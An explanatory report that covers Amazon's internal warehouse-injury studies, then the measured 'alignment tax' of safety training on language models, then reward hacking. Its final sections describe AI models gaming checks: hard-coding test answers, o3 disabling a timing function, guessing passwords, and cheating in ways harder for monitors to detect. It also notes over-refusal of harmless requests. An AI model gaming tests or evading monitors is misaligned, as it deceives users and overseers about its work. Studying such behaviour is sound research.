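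Most of what outsiders know about that study, Project Soteria, comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The Republican minority had no part in writing it, and the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, had already accused Amazon of "unacceptable corporate greed" in the letter that opened the inquiry. The staff interviewed 135 workers but obtained only eight internal documents on speed and injuries, so their account of what Amazon decided has gaps. But the documents they quote are Amazon's own, so they are harder to dismiss than the staff's conclusions.

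### What Project Soteria found

In the first months of the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The Soteria team wanted to know why, so that Amazon could keep the rates low. It analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted, disciplinary warnings and past injuries. Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight they lifted.

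In jobs with numerical targets, Amazon normally sends automatic warnings to the slowest 5% of workers and can fire those who are warned repeatedly. It paused this system in March 2020, and the team concluded that the pause helped reduce injuries. At some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal.

The other policy was flexible time, meaning paid or unpaid hours that workers can take off without risking their jobs. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

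These estimates are less certain than they seem. Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in March 2020 but also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pause in monitoring from everything else that changed. Workers who could take time off could rest a strained shoulder at home and never report it, so reported injuries may have fallen by more than actual injuries. A worker with a sore back may also slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury, which would make the warning look like the cause.

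### What Amazon's leaders decided

The team asked to keep speed warnings paused while it studied them further, and apparently also to test more flexible time at a few warehouses. Amazon's leaders rejected both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The team then began looking for the fastest pace that would keep injuries below a chosen level.

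The Project Soteria team also suggested sending warnings to only the slowest 3% of workers. Amazon did this when it restarted the system two months later, in October 2020, but afterwards went back to 5%. The change to 3% casts doubt on Amazon's claim that it never used Project Soteria. It also casts doubt on the committee staff's statements, in places, that they saw no evidence of Amazon adopting any of the project's recommendations. Still, Amazon might have chosen 3% for its own reasons.

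The published documents don't show how much output Amazon's leaders expected to lose by continuing the pause, so we can't tell whether continuing it would have cost the company money or whether its leaders didn't want to find out.

### Rotating jobs and picking faster

At Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry shelves to workers called pickers, who take out the items customers ordered. Between April and June 2021, the Soteria team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, and strain injuries fell by half. Average picks fell 13%, from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot they had risen above their starting level.

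The report doesn't say how long the dip lasted or how far above 300 the rate settled. Suppose pickers lost 40 picks an hour for four weeks and then settled at 310. The extra 10 picks an hour would make up the loss in 16 weeks, and after that the warehouse would be safer and more productive. A manager judged on this month's output would see only the loss, much like an executive trying to meet an earnings forecast. The team asked Amazon's leaders to help cover the temporary cost.

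This is the most encouraging result in the documents, but it comes from one warehouse over about three months. The staff report mentions no comparison site and doesn't give the number of injuries. If injuries fell from eight to four, for example, that could easily be luck. Picks per hour also leave out the work pickers did in their other job. Amazon considered trying rotation at eight more sites and says publicly that it uses some form of rotation, but the committee found no evidence that the company made this programme permanent.

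The team's "optimized" plan would have raised the pace by 21%, from 282 picks an hour to 341, without making a worker more likely to get hurt on a given day. Amazon would have needed full staffing, 26% above its usual standard, and more than 600% more unpaid time off. The plan also called for many more disciplinary warnings, which is odd given what the team had found about warnings and injuries. The committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

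If the model behind the plan was right, Amazon could have offset the risk of a faster pace by paying for more staff and letting people rest. Each picker would have handled 21% more items at the same daily risk, so there would have been 17% fewer injuries per item. Total injuries would have fallen if Amazon had shipped the same number of items, because that would have taken fewer hours of picking. If Amazon had kept picking hours the same and shipped more, the total would not have changed.

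### A limit on picks per shift

In Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists looked for a pace that pickers' backs could tolerate. The project plan, reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, sets a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per hour of actual work. In August 2021, pickers at robotic warehouses averaged 2,398 a shift. The ergonomists estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strain injuries by 19.1%.

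The ergonomists seem to have based that estimate on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to picks, since 1,940 is exactly 19.1% below 2,398. This makes the estimate less informative. If risk does fall in proportion to picks, the limit wouldn't reduce the total number of injuries unless Amazon also shipped less. Picking the same number of items would take about 24% more shifts, each with 19% less risk, so about the same number of injuries would be spread over more people (1.24 × 0.81 ≈ 1).

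The limit would prevent injuries if risk rises faster than the number of picks. That is plausible, since the ergonomists describe strain injuries as damage that builds up over a shift until the tissue gives way. But another of the project's estimates is that 100 extra picks per shift raise the risk of injury by only 0.7–0.9%. At that rate, the limit would reduce the risk per shift by about 4%, far too little to make up for the extra shifts. (That figure may cover more than strain injuries, so the two estimates may not be comparable.)

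Amazon's researchers planned an experiment that could have answered the question. They would choose 25 robotic warehouses at random, enforce the pace limit there for four months and compare injuries with those at similar warehouses. Software would check each picker's pace, offer a break to anyone above the limit and require a break for anyone who stayed above it for the hour. They first wanted to try the software at one warehouse to see how much it disrupted operations.

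Amazon says the smaller test showed that the breaks were ineffective, but the test is little evidence of whether slower picking is safer. An Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, and according to the plan, one warehouse was too few to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon apparently never enforced the limit anywhere, which would mean that the 25-warehouse experiment never happened.

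### Why fast workers can have fewer injuries

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots to give pickers 10 to 15 seconds before the next shelf arrived. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked Core AI, an internal group of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100, and Core AI suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". It advised against trying slower robots, and Amazon dropped the idea.

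Core AI's numbers could be right even if it is wrong about the robots. Suppose a skilled picker handles 250 items an hour with a 2% yearly risk of injury, which would rise to 3% at 300 items. A less skilled picker handles 100 items an hour with a 4% risk, which would rise to 5% at 150. The faster picker is safer, but pushing either picker to speed up raises their risk of injury.

Core AI acknowledged some of these limits. It had no data on the pace that managers expected and couldn't follow a worker from one day to the next. Someone who slowed down because of a painful wrist would therefore count as a slow worker who got hurt. Core AI advised cancelling a trial of slower robots, although the trial would have been a much better test than either team's analysis.

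Amazon instead tried more frequent safety meetings for new employees, and concluded that they reduced strain injuries. The committee's staff call the meetings superficial, but if the result is real, Amazon reduced these injuries with little effect on output.

Amazon now cites Core AI's criticism as the reason to disregard Soteria. The criticism may be sound, but it can't be why leaders rejected the first recommendations in 2020, two years before Core AI looked at the data. The only reason in the documents from that year is the effect on productivity and delivery.

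### Amazon's reply

Amazon calls the Senate report selective and outdated. It says its in-house economists found Soteria "flawed and inaccurate", and that little can be learned about a workforce of more than 800,000 from 135 interviews. It also says its performance targets reflect what most people at a site already achieve. Amazon points to adjustable workstations and to software that directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

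Amazon mainly argues that deliveries got faster while injuries fell. From 2019 to 2023, the rate of injuries needing more than first aid fell by 28% in the United States, and the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 75%. Amazon says it speeds up deliveries by storing products closer to customers, not by pushing workers harder. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Sets Prime Delivery Speed Record in 2025* reports the same explanation for that year's record.

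The fall in injuries while deliveries sped up is good evidence that fast delivery doesn't have to hurt warehouse workers. It doesn't rebut Soteria's findings, which were about how fast people handle items. If deliveries sped up for reasons other than faster picking, the fall in injuries can't show that faster picking is safe.

The timing of the fall also matters. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, publishes injury rates from the data that Amazon submits to OSHA. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023), the rate fell by nearly 27% in 2020, which implies about 9.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2019. The later figures are from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025):

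| Year | Injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 9.0 |
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 6.0 |

The union figures agree with the 28% fall in injuries that Amazon reports, but nearly all of that fall came in 2020, when Amazon paused speed warnings for about half the year. Injuries rose again in 2021 after the warnings returned. They then fell by 24% over three years with the warnings in place, so Amazon must have found other ways to reduce them or had fewer inexperienced workers.

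Amazon reports that the injury rate at its American warehouses fell by another 16% in 2025 and that it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019. But it had pledged to halve its injury rate by 2025, and the 2024 rate was still 80% above that target. The reported 16% fall would bring the rate to about 5.0, still roughly 50% above the target.

The two sides also disagree about how Amazon's injury rate compares with that of other companies. Amazon compares its warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because its own buildings in this comparison average 1,400. But Amazon itself accounts for 79% of jobs and 86% of injuries at warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, according to The Nation (2024). Its injury rate is therefore only about 9% above the group's average but 63% above the average for the rest of the group.

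### The Washington case

Washington state tried to prove in court that Amazon's pace of work was dangerous. In 2022 its inspectors judged 10 of the 12 work processes they examined at a warehouse in Kent to be hazardous, and the state proposed a $60,000 fine for a wilful violation (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, 2022). The state also cited Amazon over warehouses in DuPont and Sumner.

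In July 2024, after six weeks of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out all four citations. Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programmes robust and saw no substantial link between its high injury rates and specific jobs. The state's appeals board upheld his decision that October, and the state said it would take the case to superior court.

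The ruling is evidence in Amazon's favour because the judge heard expert testimony from both sides, including on Soteria's flaws. But the state had to prove that the pace was hazardous, and its failure to do so doesn't show that the pace was safe.

The fine would have been trivial even if the state had won. The committee's staff count more than 50 federal safety violations over two years, with proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000. Amazon earned that much profit about every four minutes in 2023. Injuries cost the company more through compensation and lost staff, but fines add almost nothing to φ, the share of the harm it bears.

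### What warehouse robots do to injuries

Robots take over the walking and much of the heavy lifting, which could reduce injuries without slowing anyone down. Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. They linked robots to 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and attributed at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work.

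The increase was especially large around Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Workers at robotic sites said the job was less exhausting than at older warehouses, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour.

Whether robots increase total injuries depends on what share of injuries were severe before the robots arrived. If a traditional warehouse has 10 severe and 10 non-severe injuries a year, robots would change those numbers to 6 and 17.7, increasing the total by about 19%. The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe. If the robotic warehouse also shipped twice as many items, it would have 41% fewer injuries per item, but someone who worked there full time would still be more likely to get hurt.

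The study counts an injury as severe if the worker misses work, and as non-severe if the worker moves to lighter duties. If robotic warehouses are better at finding light work for people with back injuries, some of the change could come from how injuries are classified. The same problem affects Amazon's 75% fall in injuries that keep people off work.

An internal Amazon study from 2022 also suggests that pace matters most for injuries at robotic sites. Across 64 months, the correlation between productivity and injuries was 0.76 at the main type of robotic warehouse and between 0.01 and 0.28 at three other types. But busy months also bring in inexperienced workers, and an Amazon witness criticised the study for ignoring how long people had been in the job.

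Amazon's robots may not be typical. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research linking industrial robots to fewer injuries in the United States and Germany and fewer compensation claims in South Korea, but more sick leave in Norwegian manufacturing. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of another American retailer. Those at robotic sites reported less control over their work and lower job satisfaction than those who pulled carts by hand, and found the work no less physically demanding. The worst ratings came from workers whose robots brought shelves to a fixed station, as Amazon's do. Workers whose robots moved around the warehouse with them reported lower physical demands and were less inclined to quit.

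## Training AI models on human feedback, and the alignment tax

Alignment training changes the AI product itself, whereas an Amazon customer gets the same parcel however carefully the picker worked. Training on human feedback, which came out of alignment research, turned language models into assistants people would pay for. It also made the models better at some tasks and worse at others.

### How a model learns from human feedback

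Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but predicting text is different from helping a user. In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It replied with three more requests for stories, perhaps because writing prompts often appear in lists.

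Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
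3. The language model practised on about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the scores imply a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. During practice, the algorithm subtracts a penalty when the model's answers drift far from the ones it would have given after step one. Without the penalty, the model could settle on strange answers that the reward model overrates. Raters can also overrate an answer, for example because it flatters them, and the reward model then learns their mistake.

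### Why alignment became the product

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The computing needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so customers could get answers they liked better with less than 1% of the computing. Jan Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in computing, and by that measure it was far below zero.

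The training also took little computing power. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT required 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, which may be why Leike's guess at the development tax was higher.

In the profit model, training on human feedback is a kind of safety that raises profit only through its effect on output. But OpenAI was mostly selling a model that followed instructions, and during training it put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 produced more questions. When researchers told the models to be offensive, InstructGPT's text was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT did make things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a document. That protects the customer,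 whereas refusing to help a shoplifter protects a shop that isn't the customer.

### The first measurements

Human feedback also lowered some of GPT-3's test scores. OpenAI's main remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the third step. These are the scores for the largest model:

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
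| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP, no examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The prompts in the first three rows included a few solved examples. The remedy recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. It also doubled the training time, so OpenAI replaced part of the performance tax with a development tax.

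Without examples in the prompt, the remedy recovered only 15% of the loss on DROP. Some of that loss may come from the style of the answers, because the test compares the words of each answer with a short reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can therefore be right and still score badly.

Few customers would have noticed the losses anyway, because tests like these mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

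Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, training models with up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless as well as helpful. After this training, small models did worse on a wide variety of tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. Training on human feedback also improved the programming ability of models that Anthropic had already trained on code. Bai, Jones and colleagues warn that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusion about large ones.

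As Bai and colleagues mention, size might not be the whole explanation. The 52-billion-parameter models had written most of the answers that raters compared, so the small models were learning from text unlike their own.

Anthropic also found that helpfulness and harmlessness were in tension. A reward model trained only on harmlessness ratings did much worse than chance at predicting which answer people would find more helpful. Some early versions of the assistant told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Raters had been picking the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a difficult request, and it could score highly just by refusing. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on more requests for help. Its later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with feedback from an AI model.

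### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Recent studies calculate the tax by subtraction:

alignment tax = benchmark score before safety training − score after

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) define the alignment tax this way, though many papers call it the "safety tax". If the model improves, the tax is negative.

The baseline for measuring the alignment tax has changed since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic started from raw models that were bad at following instructions, so their results included the large gain from making a model helpful. Newer studies usually start with a finished assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. They measure the part of alignment that customers are least likely to pay for, so it's not surprising that they find a tax more often.

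In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which has a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
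|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B before safety training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |

The tax from DirectRefusal is 63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points. Other researchers had built s1.1-32B from an ordinary Qwen model that scores 40.76, so DirectRefusal erased more than the model had gained from reasoning training. With SafeChain, the tax is 63.40 − 56.31 = 7.09 points, but the model still answers almost a third of the harmful questions.

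Training on SafeChain lowers a model's reasoning score by about a quarter of a point for each percentage point of harmful answers it removes. Between SafeChain's result and DirectRefusal's, the score drops by about 0.8 points for each further percentage point removed. Reasoning seems to suffer more with each further reduction in harmful answers, although the two datasets differ in more than how strongly they reduce them.

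DirectRefusal is also a crude method. The training took ten minutes on eight chips and used 1,000 examples to teach the model to think briefly and then refuse. This probably makes the model think less about maths problems too. The average is also rather noisy, because a third of it comes from a maths competition with only 30 questions, where the model's score fell from 12 right answers to four.

Huang and colleagues found a much smaller tax when they trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain. Its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, fell by only 1.01 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the text resembles the model's own, since a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text. But the share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the tax may have been small because the training changed so little. A third model, LIMO, lost eight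 points on GPQA and became no safer.

### Protecting what the model already knows

One proposed cause of the tax is forgetting. Every training step changes the model's parameters a little, and some of the parameters that help it refuse a request for bomb-making instructions may also help it do algebra, so training it to refuse could make it worse at algebra. Sun and colleagues stress that forgetting is only one of several causes, along with poor training data and badly chosen settings.

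Their remedy is to remove from each safety update the directions of change that would affect the model's general abilities. They find these directions by running a few hundred examples of ordinary tasks through the model. If an update would move the model 3 units in a direction that affects general ability and 4 units in another that doesn't, only the 4-unit change is kept. This protects only the abilities that the examples cover. It also works only for small steps, so the algorithm has to find the directions again every few steps.

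Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of following precise instructions from 64.33 to 51.94, while training with the constraint lowered it only to 63.96. The model refused harmful requests about as well either way. The constraint did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the model's score fell from 73.50 to 72.14 after ordinary safety training and to 70.64 with the constraint. On a Llama model, the constraint recovered only 60% of the loss in instruction-following. It also lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

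*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar constraint in a method called NSPO and reports almost no tax. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.80 on a maths test before safety training, 44.63 after an older method called SafeRLHF, and 75.05 after NSPO. Llama3-8B's corresponding scores on another maths test were 75.44, 51.71 and 76.42.

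The comparison with SafeRLHF makes the new method look better than it is. In the same experiments, SafeRLHF made both models more likely to give harmful answers. On one safety test, Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from about 14% to 32%. Qwen therefore did not gain safety in exchange for the 30 points it lost in maths.

A constraint can also preserve a model's abilities by preventing it from learning much. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) retested NSPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average ability score barely changed, from 68.90 to 68.86, but so did the success rate of harmful requests, from 4.59% to 4.68%. NSPO did improve safety on a newer Qwen model. This retest isn't neutral either, because Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SafeSteer, which adjusts only the 50 or so words and word fragments most closely tied to refusing. On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeSteer cut the success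 rate of harmful requests to 1.48% with no loss of ability, but on Llama-3-8B it reduced the rate only from 3.75% to 3.54%.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including the blunter approach of freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

### Training on the model's own words

The other proposed cause is that safety examples usually come from people or another model, so copying them teaches the model being trained someone else's style of reasoning along with the refusals. To avoid this, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the model on its own answers in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*.

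Researchers make a frozen copy of the model and give it extra instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The original model is given only the request and writes its answer. At each word, the training algorithm compares the two models' probabilities for the next word and nudges the original's towards the copy's. Where the probabilities already match, almost nothing changes. They differ mostly in the first ten or so words of an answer, where a model either begins to refuse or writes something like "Sure", so the training leaves most of the model's reasoning unchanged.

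These are the average scores on five tests of maths, science and coding, with the share of harmful answers in brackets:

| Model | Before | After SafeChain | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72 (66%) | 39.05 (47%) | 47.98 (15%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42 (49%) | 66.31 (41%) | 72.00 (4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04 (27%) | 84.26 (34%) | 86.58 (2%) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23 (73%) | 59.80 (51%) | 60.94 (32%) |
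| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00 (55%) | 69.52 (34%) | 71.76 (9%) |

On-policy training made every model safer and had a lower tax than SafeChain on every model. For Qwen3-8B the tax was negative, which is the best result in any of these studies.

Among the Qwen3 models, the tax from SafeChain shrinks with size and disappears at 8 billion parameters, as Anthropic's results from 2022 would suggest. But SafeChain also made Qwen3-8B more harmful. Among the R1-Distill models, the larger one had the higher tax, and Huang and colleagues found a tax of seven points at 32 billion parameters. Size may reduce the tax, but it doesn't remove it by itself.

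On-policy training also increased refusals of harmless requests, which the reasoning average doesn't measure. On one set of these requests, refusals rose from 0.5% to 11% for Qwen3-8B and from zero to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) proposes a broader measure of the alignment tax, the usefulness that a model loses on requests it ought to answer. By that measure, Qwen3-8B probably did incur a tax, even though its reasoning scores rose.

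### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also start work on alignment earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. For one model, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

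They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the invented documents. On scenarios the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had gone through the same assistant training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates still differed, at 34% and 9%.

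The average loss on seven tests of ability was at most 4 percentage points. That is a small alignment tax, but a lab whose customers compare models on benchmarks would notice it. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a lab could try this without retraining a model from scratch.

The main weakness is that these are multiple-choice questions. A model trained on thousands of documents about well-behaved AI can identify the option a good AI would choose, but it might still act differently during a long task when a shortcut would help.

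### Why these results may not carry over to leading labs

Researchers disagree on whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and says that even the better remedies leave a slight loss. The results from Anthropic's large models and from Qwen3-8B contradict that definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful. It notes that the studies measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

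Nearly all of the recent evidence comes from small open models. The largest in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested their remedies only on models with 8 billion or fewer. Most of these studies also add safety training to a model that someone else has finished training. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of what a developer does. DeepSeek, for example, says it trained R1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage. A lab that trains for all three at once can monitor the reasoning scores and change the mix when they fall, much as OpenAI did with pretraining text in 2022. The tax at a leading lab could therefore be well below the figures for s1.1-32B.

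The alignment tax could also be higher for other kinds of safety. Apart from Tice and colleagues' work, the recent studies mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Training a model to refuse to help someone build a bomb is a fairly simple change, but making sure that it doesn't deceive its developers could impose a much higher tax, which refusal tests can't measure.

Outsiders can't calculate the alignment tax on a commercial model unless its developer publishes the model's score from just before safety training. If a lab puts alignment data into every stage, including pretraining, there is no such score. The lab would have to train a second model without that data and compare the two. Tice and colleagues could do this because each of their models took only the equivalent of about 20,000 hours of computing on a single chip. A leading lab would have to pay for its most expensive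 training run twice.

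## AI models that cheat on tasks or flatter users

Studies of the alignment tax usually use a model's test score to measure how useful it is. But a model can raise its score by cheating the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Customers who pay for working software have good reason to object to such cheating. They are less likely to object to flattery, which many of them enjoy and rate highly.

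### Passing tests without solving the problem

Suppose a customer asks an AI model for a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and gives it two tests, that 0 must return 32 and 100 must return 212. The model could write a program that multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, or it could cheat by writing one that only returns 32 for 0 and 212 for 100. Both programs pass, but the second can't convert 20 degrees. Anthropic (2025) calls the second approach hard-coding in its system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's pre-release tests.

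Models probably learn to cheat in training. Developers give a model a programming task, run hidden tests on its code and reinforce whatever it did if the code passes. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that this reinforces any code that passes the tests, whether it is a real solution or a trick.

The non-profit METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time.

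Researchers can catch cheating by giving a model tasks it can't pass honestly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which one test checks for a wrong value. In the temperature example, a third test might pass only if 50 degrees gives 120 instead of 122. The instructions forbid changing the tests or writing special cases for them, so a model that passes them all has almost certainly cheated.

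### How often models cheat

Measured cheating rates vary greatly, mostly because cheating is much easier on some tasks than others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) covers machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut, and other AI models judged whether each solution used it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for impossible coding problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers coding tasks from that model's training.

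| Source | Model and task | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, general software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3, one AI research task | Every run |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible problems | 37.5% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Several models, planted shortcuts | 57.1% of judgements |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, coding tasks in training | About 0.06% earned a reward by cheating |

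METR found cheating more than 43 times as common on its AI research tasks as on its general software tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30% on the research tasks. On those tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may also have suggested it. The rates for impossible problems and planted shortcuts come from tests designed to catch cheating, so they don't measure how often models cheat on customers' ordinary requests.

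Anthropic's 0.06% figure includes only cheating that worked. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20–28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. If the two figures cover similar tasks, only about one in 330 of Mythos 5.1's attempts earned a reward. Successful cheating would then be rare mostly because the tasks were well guarded, rather than because the model seldom tried to cheat.

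Gui also found many attempts to cheat that could not succeed. He gave coding models 20 difficult tasks, such as bug fixes, from large open-source projects, after removing later versions of the code and blocking internet access. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The models typically started honestly and began searching when they got stuck.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether training causes models to cheat. They compared four open models before and after training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. All four cheated more afterwards, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in others, such as office work. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since before this training some of the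 models made too little progress on the complicated tasks to cheat at all.

Telling a model not to cheat often has little effect. It made almost no difference to o3 on the task where METR tried it. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about valid solutions reduced cheating by only 6.21 percentage points. Prompting helped more with Mythos Preview, whose cheating rate on impossible problems fell from 37.5% to 20%.

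### What a lab gives up by stopping it

Stopping a model from cheating can look like an alignment tax even when the model loses no ability. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software problems. The model scored 91.2% under standard conditions and 82.0% under stricter ones. Cursor attributes gaps like this to reward hacking, including the use of known fixes. If safety training stopped a model from using those fixes, comparing its scores before and after training would show a tax of about nine points, even though it could program as well as before. Customers might still miss some of the lost behaviour, because finding an existing fix for a bug is useful if the model says it did so.

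The most direct evidence on real ability comes from OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring*. OpenAI had a second model read an agent's chain of thought for signs of cheating, and made its verdict part of the training reward. With a small amount of this training, the agents became more capable as well as better behaved, so the alignment tax was negative. That makes sense, because a model that can't get a reward by cheating has to learn to program. But METR reports that OpenAI also found models could respond to such training by cheating in ways that were harder to detect.

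Mythos 5.1 was less likely to earn rewards by cheating than the earlier Claude models, whose rates were between 0.12% and 0.44%. It also beat its predecessor on most tests of ability. The two models differ in many other ways, so this shows only that any loss of ability from reducing cheating was smaller than the gains from Anthropic's other changes.

The work can still impose a development tax. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer, Anthropic noticed that some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password. The model could earn a reward by guessing common passwords, and it kept guessing in tasks where guessing had never been rewarded. An audit found that around half of these computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

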